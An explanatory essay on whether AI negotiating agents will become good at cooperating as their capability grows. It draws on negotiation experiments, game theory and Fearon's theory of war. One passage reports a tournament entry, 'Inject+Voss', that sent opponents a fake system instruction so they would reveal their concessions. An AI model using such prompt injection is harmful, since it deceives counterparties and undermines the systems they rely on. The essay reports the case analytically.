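# Whether AI systems will become good at cooperating simply by becoming more capable

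## What cooperative competence is, and what "by default" could mean

Cooperative competence is skill at finding, agreeing on and keeping to arrangements that make all the parties better off, given the goals they already have. People use it when they settle a strike or divide an inheritance. AI researchers began studying it because firms have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision), and governments may one day do the same with more serious matters. Some researchers expect AI systems to acquire the skill simply by becoming more capable, since it helps with almost any goal and customers will pay for it. Others doubt that AI systems will acquire it in time, or that it would be enough, because bargaining often fails even between people who are good at it.

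### One contract, three endings

Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models bargain over a simplified supply contract, with one agent acting for a manufacturer and the other for a retailer. Each unit costs the manufacturer 30 and sells in the shop for 60. Only the retailer's agent knows whether demand is strong (80 units on average) or weak (40 units). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and if they don't agree within ten rounds, both firms get nothing.

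If demand is strong, the best order is 80 units, which gives the two firms an expected gain of about 2,160 to share, allowing for the chance that some stock goes unsold. In a good outcome, the agents immediately agree on 80 units for 3,480, and each firm gains about 1,080.

In a worse outcome, the agents reach a deal, but the manufacturer's agent thinks demand is weak and they settle on 40 units, which reduces the joint gain to about 1,200. Delay can also reduce the gain. If each round of waiting takes a tenth off the value of a contract, the good deal is worth only about 1,750 by round three. Or the agents hold out over the price until the tenth round has passed, and both firms get zero even though many contracts would have been profitable for both. Waste and breakdown are both bargaining failures, in which parties who could all gain either lose part of the gain or reach no agreement.

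In the experiment's 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gain before any penalty for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would need 1.25. After the delay penalty, they kept 66.2% of the gain, compared with 96.4% for ideal bargainers. Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test, because a round between language models takes seconds and the penalty for waiting was a number in the prompt.

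A signed contract is not proof of success either. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Walking away is sometimes the competent choice. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) included cases where the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so any deal would hurt at least one of them. Where a mutually acceptable deal was possible, the leading models among the 13 tested nearly always closed one, but they differed widely in how much of the gain they took for their own side. Those differences are weak evidence about cooperative competence, because haggling over a single price only divides a fixed total between the two parties. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week staff marketplace in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. More capable agents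 sold for more and bought for less, so they were better at claiming value, but it remains unclear whether they created more of it.

### Four abilities

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, divide the skill into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means predicting what one's actions will lead to and what others will do, which usually takes some grasp of what they want and believe. In one published example, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between topics C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row gets 1 from working together on either topic, 0 from working alone on D, and −0.1 from working alone on C. If Row knows what Column wants, both choose C and get 1 each. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to pick either topic, Row expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, and so picks D. Row then gets 0 and Column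 gets 0.5. Both do worse because Row didn't know Column's preference, even though neither was greedy.

Sometimes two parties need to talk even when both know all the facts. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Hunting hare is safe but yields less than sharing a stag, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worse than if he had hunted hare. Each may therefore hunt hare for fear that the other will. One hunter can solve this by saying he will hunt stag, because if he expects the other to believe him, hunting stag is his best choice. Talking helps much less when the parties' interests conflict and each can gain by misleading the other.

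Commitment is the ability to bind oneself, so that others can rely on a promise or a threat. A driver in heavy traffic might make room for a car that needs to cross several lanes, but only if the other driver can commit to crossing rather than staying in front. Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape the situation for everyone, such as driving on one side of the road, courts and reputation scores. The supply contract needs all four. The manufacturer's agent has to work out what the retailer can sell, the retailer's agent has to make an honest report of weak demand believable, and both firms rely on a commitment to pay after delivery, backed by contract law.

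Institutions are a slightly odd entry in a list of skills, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the four are only mostly cognitive. A brilliant negotiator in a country without courts has the intelligence to make a deal but no court to enforce it. This complicates the idea of competence by default. A more capable model may well understand and communicate better with no further effort from anyone, but the means of making promises binding are partly outside the model, and someone has to build them.

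The skill also has to carry over to strangers. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) define cooperative intelligence as achieving mutual gains across a wide range of settings and partners. They tested it in a contest where agents met unfamiliar partners in simulated situations, such as haggling and collective labour action. They found that the agents were weakest where success depended on persuasion or on enforcing norms.

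### Skill is not niceness

Cooperative skill is different from cooperative disposition, the willingness to help others or share with them, although in everyday speech a cooperative person is a kind one. The supply contract shows how much the two can differ.

A kind agent acting for the manufacturer might want to spare the retailer the risk of unsold stock, so it might offer 40 units at cost, for 1,200, without asking about demand. If demand is strong, the retailer would gain 1,200 and the manufacturer nothing. An agent that cares only about the manufacturer's profit might instead ask for the sales history, work out that 80 units will sell, and propose 80 units for 3,300. The manufacturer would then gain 900 and the retailer about 1,260. The retailer does better with the selfish agent because that agent found a deal with a larger total gain and knew it had to leave the retailer enough to accept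 the deal.

Allan Dafoe, the paper's lead author and by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made the same distinction in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Dafoe granted that today's chatbots are nice, but said they mostly deal with single users, and that firms sending an agent into a negotiation will want "a faithful delegate" to their own interests. Cooperation then depends on whether faithful delegates of different principals (the people, firms or states they act for) can find deals that suit them all.

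An experiment supports keeping the two apart. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by 253 people. Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often, but in the deals they reached, they claimed less value for themselves and created no more joint value than colder agents did. Dominant agents claimed more value but created less. The best all-round entry told its agent to prepare at length by ranking its own priorities, guessing the other side's and setting a point at which to walk away. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so these differences came from the agents' manner and method, not from raw capability.

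Researchers have also begun to measure the disposition separately from capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places the drive to collaborate on a scale from −3 to +3. An agent at either end can get the answer wrong, by insisting on teamwork when a task calls for working alone or by working alone when the task calls for help.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The contract is a mixed-motive situation because both firms want a deal but disagree about how to split the gain. Most situations involve at least this much common interest. Two sides have nothing to cooperate about only when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues note that there are 144 distinct games when two players have two choices each and only their rankings of the outcomes matter, and that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

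Common interest does not guarantee a good result, and the standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let two firms agree to swap research data, each sending its half before seeing the other's. To cooperate is to send the real data, and to defect is to send junk. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use (firm A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
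| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. So A defects either way, B does the same for the same reason, and both get 0. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Both firms would prefer the outcome where each gets 1, but neither can reach it alone, and better information would not help because nothing is hidden. A conditional commitment would help. If A could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B would get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

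Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose that after each swap there is some chance p of another, and that B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying A's last move. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). If it always defects, it gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Always cooperating is therefore better when p is above one third. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

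Cooperation also depends on how far ahead the players reason. If both know that the tenth swap is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This reasoning works only if each player knows how long the game is, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about as many steps as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that modelling another mind more deeply, which usually helps cooperation, can sometimes destroy it. They cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly. Better reasoning therefore does not always improve cooperation, though this doesn't show that cleverer agents cooperate less in general.

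### Three claims under one name

People who say AI will learn to cooperate by default may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

On the mildest reading of "by default", making AI more capable also produces some cooperative skill. Dafoe accepts this, telling 80,000 Hours that almost any way of developing AI should produce some. The supply-contract experiment partly supports this. Before any charge for delay, the weakest tier of models captured 91.0% of the available gain and the strongest 98.9%. With the charge included, both tiers captured about 65%, because the stronger models bargained for longer. The skill can be patchy even among teammates. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Models have improved a good deal since that January 2026 result, but it shows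 that agents able to do the work alone could still be poor at doing it together.

A stronger claim is that cooperative skill keeps pace with the power to do damage. This depends less on how much skill AI systems have than on whether they gain it before they gain that power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* asks whether any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes people at most tasks, that is capable enough to enter a costly conflict will also be capable enough to avoid it. A costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. Even if skill improved every year, the answer could still be no if the capacity for attack improved faster. Dafoe's case for working on cooperation rests on this gap, and the aim is to develop the skill earlier relative to everything else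 AI can do.

The strongest claim is that cooperative competence grows until coordination problems disappear. Dafoe named this the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits the phrase to a private communication, where it meant that "sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AIs". In the interview, Dafoe described a more sweeping version, in which cooperative competence scales "to sort of infinity" and AGIs solve the world's collective problems. Dafoe does not endorse the hypothesis, but says that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two prominent writers on AI safety, have argued that cooperation between AGIs is very important and will come as a by-product.

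Whether the hypothesis holds affects where people should put their effort. If it does, Dafoe says, one can work on making AI safe and aligned (so that it does what its principals intend) and leave war, trade disputes and the climate to the AGIs. Work on cooperation would then achieve little, and money has already gone into it. According to GovAI's page on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the 2020 paper led to a $15 million foundation for research on these problems. A sceptic of that research doesn't need the boldest claim to be true. If AI systems reliably became skilled at cooperating before they had the power to do serious harm, the most urgent reason for the research would be gone without capability coming anywhere close to infinity. The by-product claim is too weak to settle the matter, since both camps accept it.

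### Having the skill and avoiding the conflict

The two versions of Dafoe's hypothesis also differ in that the private wording is about what AIs will be able to do, while the version in the interview is about what will happen as a result. A person can consistently believe that AIs will be skilled at cooperating and that this skill won't be enough to avoid costly conflict.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest reason to do so. Both firms can understand the table completely and talk for as long as they like, and they still defect in a single round. Political scientists and economists have traced many real failures, including wars, to obstacles that can arise even between intelligent parties: private information, unenforceable promises, and incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that if an agent is spiteful enough to value its rival's losses above its own gains, there may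 be no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting, however skilled they are. Cooperation that succeeds for the parties can also harm outsiders, as a price-fixing cartel does.

The claim that competent agents will cooperate is worth arguing about only if competence means what an agent can do with the contracts, courts and means of verification that exist when it has to bargain. If competence included whatever would have produced agreement, the second question would disappear. The two firms in the table would fail because they lack the skill of commitment, and fully competent agents would never fail. The claim would then be true by definition, and we couldn't use it to predict anything.

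## The argument that usefulness and market demand will supply it

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Allan Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, made the case for cooperation by default. He had read *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and doubted that anyone needed to go far out of their way to work on the subject. He said that knowing how to cooperate helps with almost any task, so agents that lack the skill are "just bad at their job", and companies have a commercial reason to fix that. He also argued that models near or above human level should be able to work out how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people try to do.

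The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Avoiding waste helps with almost any goal. Whether an agent wants profit or a cure for malaria, it gets more of what it wants if it loses less to delay, breakdown and fighting.
2. General reasoning transfers to negotiation. Guessing what the other side needs and finding a package that suits both are problems like any others, and a better problem-solver will do them better.
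3. Buyers reject agents that bargain badly, because failed deals cost them money.
4. So training and selection will supply the skill.

The argument supports its conclusion in two ways. The first two premises imply that a capable agent has a reason to bargain well and can work out how, even if nobody trains it to. The third premise covers agents that wouldn't manage this alone, since their makers will train them or lose customers. An objection to one line of reasoning may therefore not affect the other.

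### Who holds it

Dafoe accepts much of this argument, and made a similar one about alignment in the same interview. Researchers worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe suggested that without those researchers the technique might have arrived anyway, perhaps two years later, because assistants that don't do what people want are poor products. Dafoe still favours early work on both alignment and cooperation, reasoning that the market may not supply enough of either in time.

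Dafoe says many people expect AIs to cooperate better than humans do. Dafoe credits Carl Shulman with the most compelling account of how AIs could overcome unenforceable promises, which is that they could jointly build a third AI that both sides can check for fairness. Shulman and Paul Christiano have been more guarded about whether cooperative skill will arrive by default. Both debated the question online with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who wants more people to work on bargaining between AI systems. Shulman doubted that technical research on learning among many agents would help much, since AI systems that each served their own principal could do that research once they were smart enough. Shulman expected the more important coordination problems to come earlier, between the people developing AI. If bargaining was heading for mutual destruction, a capable AI adviser should be able to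 forecast it and warn its principal.

Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and expected coordination between reasonably well-aligned AIs to look much like coordination between people. Christiano disagreed mostly about priorities, and thought the disasters Critch described would largely go away if each AI really served its principal. Neither position depends on AIs becoming so good at cooperating that coordination problems disappear.

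People can reject the default argument without expecting wars between AIs, and some of its critics are optimistic about the outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* appears alongside a forecast that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and a complaint that the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

### Human negotiators make avoidable mistakes

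The best support for the second premise comes from research on people. Many human bargaining failures come from plain mistakes rather than from obstacles that no amount of intelligence could remove, so smarter agents could do better.

One mistake negotiators make is to assume that whatever the other side wants must be bad for them. Suppose an employer and a new recruit both want the job to start in June. Each assumes that the other would prefer September, so they compromise on a date in July that neither wanted. *Lose–Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making* (Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments that included issues on which both parties wanted the same thing. Negotiators failed to notice the shared interest about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases they settled on something that both liked less than an available alternative.

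People also judge fairness in their own favour. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident in Texas. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had half an hour to settle. If they failed, both paid legal costs and a judge's figure decided the award. When people knew their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both sides had the same documents, so hidden facts can't explain the difference. People who already knew their role apparently read the evidence as favouring them, and then mistook reasonable offers for unfair ones.

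A simple exercise reduces this bias. In a follow-up study published in 1997, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Negotiations failed 4% of the time in that group and 35% of the time among the others. An AI agent could easily do this exercise before every negotiation.

These results make it quite likely that more careful reasoners would waste less. It is harder to say how much less, because the experimenters had removed many other obstacles to agreement. The litigants shared one set of facts, and any settlement was final. Outside the laboratory, a firm that reads the evidence without bias may still not know what its rival can afford to pay.

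### Whether general reasoning carries over

Language models learn from human writing, and they may learn people's mistakes along with their skills. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that an AI that infers what people want from what they do may fail to correct for biases that make people more belligerent than they would endorse on reflection. A system trained on the choices of the Texas litigants could learn that plaintiffs want at least the sum they held out for, when on reflection they would rather have settled. Greater intelligence would then make the system better at pursuing a mistaken demand.

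The experiments described earlier give some reason to expect such errors to shrink. In the supply-contract negotiations, only the weaker models signed contracts that lost money. But checking that a contract makes money is arithmetic, which is a much easier test of transfer than working out what a stranger wants.

Understanding another party may also be harder for AIs than for people, for several reasons Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours. People share a biology and much of a culture, can often read one another's faces, and want a fairly narrow range of things. When two democracies bargain, each can read the other's newspapers. AIs built by different firms might have less in common, and a negotiator has little reason to let the other side inspect its workings. Good general reasoning helps, but it can't supply the missing evidence about the other party.

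A Google DeepMind paper, *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), goes further and argues that the usual way of building capable agents works against cooperation. Training generally treats the world as a fixed source of feedback for an agent to exploit, but the world changes in response to the agent once developers release it. Suppose an agent learns from old records that suppliers cut their prices in the last week of each quarter. A single buyer using this strategy saves money, but if every buyer uses it, suppliers notice the rush and stop giving the discount. The paper calls this the self-undermining property of unilateral optimisation. On this view, agents need to take part in the process by which parties settle on one of several ways of dealing with each other.

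This argument concerns one style of training, and it weakens the premise that skill transfers automatically more than it weakens the market premise. If a firm's purchasing agent stopped saving money, the firm would complain, and the developer would have a reason to train the next version among agents that respond to it. Whether the developer would also have a reason to make that version easier to reach agreement with depends on what the firm was paying for.

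### What clients pay for

A client gains when its agent closes a deal that would otherwise have failed, and also when its agent gets a larger share of a deal's value. These two aims can conflict.

Let two agents divide 100, with nothing for either side if they fail to agree. A fair agent asks for 50. A tough agent demands 70 and won't move. Suppose that a fair agent facing this demand gives in four times out of five and walks away the fifth time. The tough agent's client then gets 70 in 80% of negotiations, an average of 56. The client on the other side averages 24. When two tough agents meet, they never agree. The table shows what a client gets on average:

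| | Other agent is fair | Other agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is fair** | 50 | 24 |
| **Own agent is tough** | 56 | 0 |

When most other agents are fair, a client does better buying the tough agent, even though it fails in a fifth of its negotiations and the fair agent never fails. The client gets 6 more than it would with the fair agent, but the other side gets 26 less, so their combined total falls by 20. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because the tough agent does what its client paid for, and a developer that trained it to raise its client's average take would regard the result as an improvement.

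The numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if the other side gave in less often. A tough demand does better than a fair one only if the other side gives in more than 50/70 of the time, or about 71%. If fair agents gave in only 60% of the time, the tough agent would average 42 and its client would be better off with a fair one, so market demand would favor fair agents.

Delegating to AI may also weaken the restraint that comes from people's aversion to risk. Somebody bargaining over a single important deal may be unwilling to risk getting nothing. If that person's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money, a certain 50 is worth 7.07 and an 80% chance of 70 is worth only 6.69, so it is better to demand the fair 50. A firm using AI to run ten thousand small negotiations cares about the average, so it does better by demanding 70, which brings in an average of 56. Dafoe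 raised a similar possibility about the AIs' own goals. Few people would stake a whole company on a coin toss between doubling it and losing it, but an AI that valued every dollar equally would be indifferent to the bet.

Clients also can't reject bad bargaining unless they notice it, and they can't easily see a gain that their agent failed to find. Suppose the manufacturer's agent in the supply contract wrongly believes that demand is weak. If the firms split the gain equally, the manufacturer's accounts would show a profit of 600, with no sign that 1,080 was possible. A firm with thousands of contracts could discover the loss by comparing two agents, but a government negotiating one treaty couldn't. Wiblin's wording allows for this, since it describes agents learning to cooperate "at least in the kind of cases where they're being used".

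Market demand also undervalues cooperation when conflict harms people outside the negotiation. Suppose a dockworkers' union and a port company bargain through AI agents, and a strike would cost each of them 10 and the port's customers a total of 80. An agent certain to prevent the strike would save 100 in all, but it is worth at most 10 to the company, which wouldn't buy it if it cost 15 more than the ordinary agent. The gap between private and total loss tends to be widest in the conflicts people worry about most, such as wars, where much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the bargaining.

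The market also gives some companies reason to favour agents that reach agreement. A marketplace that charges a commission on completed sales loses money at every impasse, whichever side caused it, and a developer that sells agents to both sides of an industry is in a similar position. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers may be well placed to deal with bargaining failures between their systems, and uses a simple model to examine whether they would do so by default. It also compares solutions that developers would have to coordinate. Coordination matters because if only one company adopts a safer way of bargaining, most of the benefit may go to its rivals. Suppose two developers both sell the tough agents in the table above, and one switches to fair agents. When their agents meet, the average for the switching developer's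 clients rises from 0 to 24, while the average for its rival's clients rises from 0 to 56. If both switched, each side would average 50.

### Tournaments and trial markets

The largest test of negotiating agents so far is the tournament reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, whose published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Entrants from over 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, and each agent negotiated with every other agent in cases ranging from a simple sale to contracts with several issues.

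One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. The other agents often walked away from it, and it claimed little value for its client, as the market premise predicts. In terms of the example above, its counterparts gave in too rarely for toughness to be worthwhile. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal. It did well at closing deals, creating value and claiming value. So a self-interested client can sometimes do best with an agent that is also good for the other side.

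MIT Sloan says warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones. But the deals they reached created no more joint value, so warmth seems to have helped mainly by keeping the other side from walking away. That is part of cooperating well, because a failed deal loses the whole gain.

A third successful entry fits the default argument less well. "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked for three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. Opponents believed it and revealed how much they would concede. The agent performed very well, especially at claiming value. A client would gladly pay for such an agent until rival agents learned to resist the trick, and then all the clients would be paying for defences as well. Little of that spending would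 increase the total value available to the negotiating parties.

Since every agent ran on the same small model, the tournament can't show what greater capability does. More capable models might prepare as thoroughly as the overall winner, "NegoMate", without being told to, and that would be evidence for transfer.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) compared models in a simulated market, where AI agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants and home repairs among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The agents searched, exchanged messages and paid. The study measured how much the customers gained from their purchases, which depended largely on finding a business that could supply what they needed. That measure is therefore closer to joint gain than the result of a contest over price would be. The strongest models came near the best possible result, but only when the search tool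 showed them suitable businesses. Results got sharply worse as the number of options grew.

Every model in the Microsoft study also showed a strong bias towards the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. The argument that buyers will reject bad agents depends on the buyers' judgement, and here the buyers were also AI agents, which chose badly. Businesses in such a market would invest in answering faster. The models date from 2025, and their successors may well be more discerning.

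Anthropic's staff marketplace, described in the previous section, gave more evidence that stronger models win a larger share of the gain than that they increase the total. The best evidence that they increase the total is still the supply-contract experiment, where stronger models captured more of the available joint gain than weaker ones did, at least before any deduction for delay. The trials suggest that capability removes some waste, mostly by preventing errors, and also helps an agent take more from a weaker counterpart. A client has no particular reason to prefer the first improvement to the second.

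### Whether selection favours good coordinators

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues that AIs will come to coordinate well whether or not customers know what they want. Evolution produced only a small part of the range of possible minds. AI designers, or some later process of competition among AIs, will sooner or later explore much more of it, and somewhere in that range there must be minds that coordinate far better than humans do. Since good coordination is a large competitive advantage, designers will aim for it, and groups of AIs that have it will displace groups that don't. Wei Dai also suggested merging into a single agent as one way AIs might coordinate, but meant the argument to hold whatever the mechanism.

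The economist Robin Hanson found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating implausible on its face. He pointed out that even parties with identical values can coordinate badly. The two stag hunters of the previous section, for example, want the same thing but may still both hunt hare.

Another reply came from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones leave more copies. Organisms that cooperate avoid wasteful fights, but an organism that benefits from others' restraint without showing any itself does better still. Selection acts on what each organism gets for itself, so cooperation does not necessarily take over. Biologists use this reasoning to explain why aggression persists in nature even though it harms the species as a whole.

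Suppose that agents with the payoffs in the bargaining table meet at random, and that developers copy whichever type earns more. While tough agents are rare, they average nearly 56 and fair ones nearly 50, so tough agents spread. As they spread, they meet each other more often and get nothing. If t is the fraction of tough agents, a tough agent averages 56(1 − t) and a fair agent averages 50(1 − t) + 24t. These averages are equal, at 44.8, when t is one fifth. The mix then stops changing, and about 10% of all negotiations fail. Every client would do better, getting 50, if all agents were fair, but copying the higher-earning type doesn't lead to that outcome.

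Wei Dai answered that the argument was always about agents with some means of making sure that cooperation is mutual, not agents that cooperate unilaterally. This changes the result, because if fair agents could recognise tough ones and always refused to deal with them, tough agents would earn nothing and disappear.

But a fair agent that refuses a tough one gives up the 24 it would have averaged by sometimes giving in. As long as any tough agents remain, an agent that sometimes gives in earns more than one that always refuses, and if enough agents did the same, toughness would become profitable again. Wei Dai's argument therefore works only if agents can bind themselves to refuse or some institution punishes toughness on everybody's behalf, and whether AIs will have such means is a question about promises rather than selection.

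Competition between groups selects for coordination within each group, but it can leave the winners as hostile to each other as before. Larger and better-organised groups can also have harder problems to settle between them. The European powers settled much of the partition of Africa by negotiation in the 1880s, but thirty years later they were at war with one another.

### When only the winner survives

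The selection described so far favours agents that get more for themselves. Some training methods instead favour agents that get more than their opponents, which can reward spite, a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone else. As Clifton describes it, if developers keep the agents that perform best relative to their rivals, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by giving up some of its own score to lower theirs. Evolutionary theorists have offered similar explanations of spite in nature.

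Suppose two agents in training would each score 10 if they left each other alone. Either can give up 1 point to lower its rival's score by 3, for instance by wrecking a deal that the rival needed more. If one agent does this, it scores 9 and its rival scores 7. It has lost a point but is now ahead by 2, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer will keep the spiteful agent. If both do it, each scores 6. Together they have lost 8 points and neither is ahead, but an agent that stopped alone would fall behind.

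How far this applies depends on how many rivals there are. With n agents, a spiteful agent that harms one rival lowers its rivals' average score by 3/(n − 1) points and still loses 1 point itself. With three agents, the rivals' average falls by 1.5, so spite puts the agent ahead by 0.5. With four, the two losses are equal. With ten, the rivals' average falls by only a third of a point, so the spiteful agent loses more than its rivals do on average. A large round robin scored on total value, like the MIT tournament, therefore gives agents little incentive to be spiteful. Head-to-head contests in which only the winner advances encourage spite however many contestants there are, because each agent only has to beat its current opponent.

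A firm with hundreds of small competitors gains almost nothing by hurting one of them. Two firms competing for a single military contract, or two states that each fear the other's dominance, have much more to gain by hurting each other, and they might instruct or train their agents to do so.

Spite on this scale also weakens the first premise, that avoiding waste helps with almost any goal, because an agent that wants its rival to lose will find some of what looks like waste useful. Clifton considers it quite unlikely that an agent would be so spiteful that conflict left it no worse off, but milder spite still reduces its net loss. Suppose that a fight would take 5 points from each side. An ordinary agent would concede anything up to 5 to avoid a fight that was otherwise certain. An agent that counted each point of its rival's loss as a gain of 0.8 would have a net loss of only 1, and would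 fight rather than concede 2. Clifton suggests finding the training environments that reward such preferences and removing them, provided that this doesn't make the agents less competitive.

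## Private information as a cause of failure between capable bargainers

If avoiding waste helps with almost any goal, it is odd that well-advised governments go to war. The political scientist James Fearon treated this as the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever terms the war ends on. The same is true of lawsuits, strikes and price wars. Fearon wanted an explanation that would hold even for leaders who reason perfectly, so his answer also bears on AI systems that reason better than people do.

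Part of Fearon's answer is that states often can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. The other part is private information, which one party has and the other doesn't, such as how badly a fight would hurt it.

### Why some settlement beats fighting

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. Each has a 0.5 probability of winning a fight, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. Each side expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight, so both do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> (as fractions of the prize), both prefer any settlement in which A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Such settlements exist as long as fighting costs either side anything.

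This result holds if neither side likes gambling for its own sake and they can divide the prize. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the parties can usually add money to the deal, link the dispute to another one or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery.

### A risk worth taking

Now suppose that only B knows what a fight would cost it. Fighting still costs A 10, but it costs B 10 if B is tough and 40 if B is weak. A tough B expects 40 from a fight, so it will concede at most 60. A weak B expects only 10, so it will concede up to 90. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is tough. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

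| | B is tough (30%) | B is weak (70%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | B accepts, A gets 60 | B accepts, A gets 60 | 60 |
| **A demands 90** | B fights, A gets 40 | B accepts, A gets 90 | 75 |

A only needs to compare demands of 60 and 90. Demanding less than 60 gives up value without making a fight less likely, and demanding something in between still provokes a tough B and takes less from a weak one than 90 would. If q is the chance that B is tough, demanding 90 yields an expected 90(1 − q) + 40q = 90 − 50q, which is more than 60 whenever q is below 0.6. Here q is 0.3, so A should demand 90 and accept a 30% risk of a fight.

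If B turns out to be tough, both sides get 40, and both would have preferred an even split. A knew this could happen and was still right to take the risk. If A were cleverer but had the same information, it would make the same demand.

It also follows that nobody can predict a fight from how well the parties reason. The political scientist Erik Gartzke made a similar point in *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon. He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

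A rule that always divided the prize equally would prevent every fight, because both types of B would accept an even split. But A would average 50 under that rule instead of 75, so it has no reason to agree to it.

The even split no longer works if B is hiding its strength rather than its costs. Suppose fighting costs each side 10, and there is a 30% chance that B is strong. B would win 90% of the time if strong and 20% of the time if weak. A strong B expects 80 from a fight and won't settle for less. A weak B can pretend to be strong, so any arrangement that always kept the peace would have to give it at least 80 too, leaving A with at most 20. A would refuse, because it expects 70 from fighting a weak B and nothing from fighting a strong one, an average of 49. No bargaining rules could guarantee peace here unless B could prove its strength.

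### Why B can't just tell A

In the demand example, a weak B that A believed to be tough would keep 40 instead of 10. Every B has reason to say it is tough, or at least none to say it is weak, so A learns nothing by asking. Fearon shows that if B can announce anything without penalty and A doesn't choose its demands at random, A will make the same demand whatever B announces.

In Fearon's historical example, from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was fairly clear, but German leaders knew that Russia would have said much the same if it were bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

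Actions can show a state's resolve more convincingly than words. A state that mobilises its army takes a risk that a less determined state might avoid. But such a signal works because it raises the danger of war, so it can start the war it was meant to prevent.

Bargainers sometimes also withhold true information because sharing it would help the other side. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought that attacking at once would give Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning. Japan knew more about both armies, and Fearon argues that it might have won concessions by correcting Russia's estimate. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the quality of their troops, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

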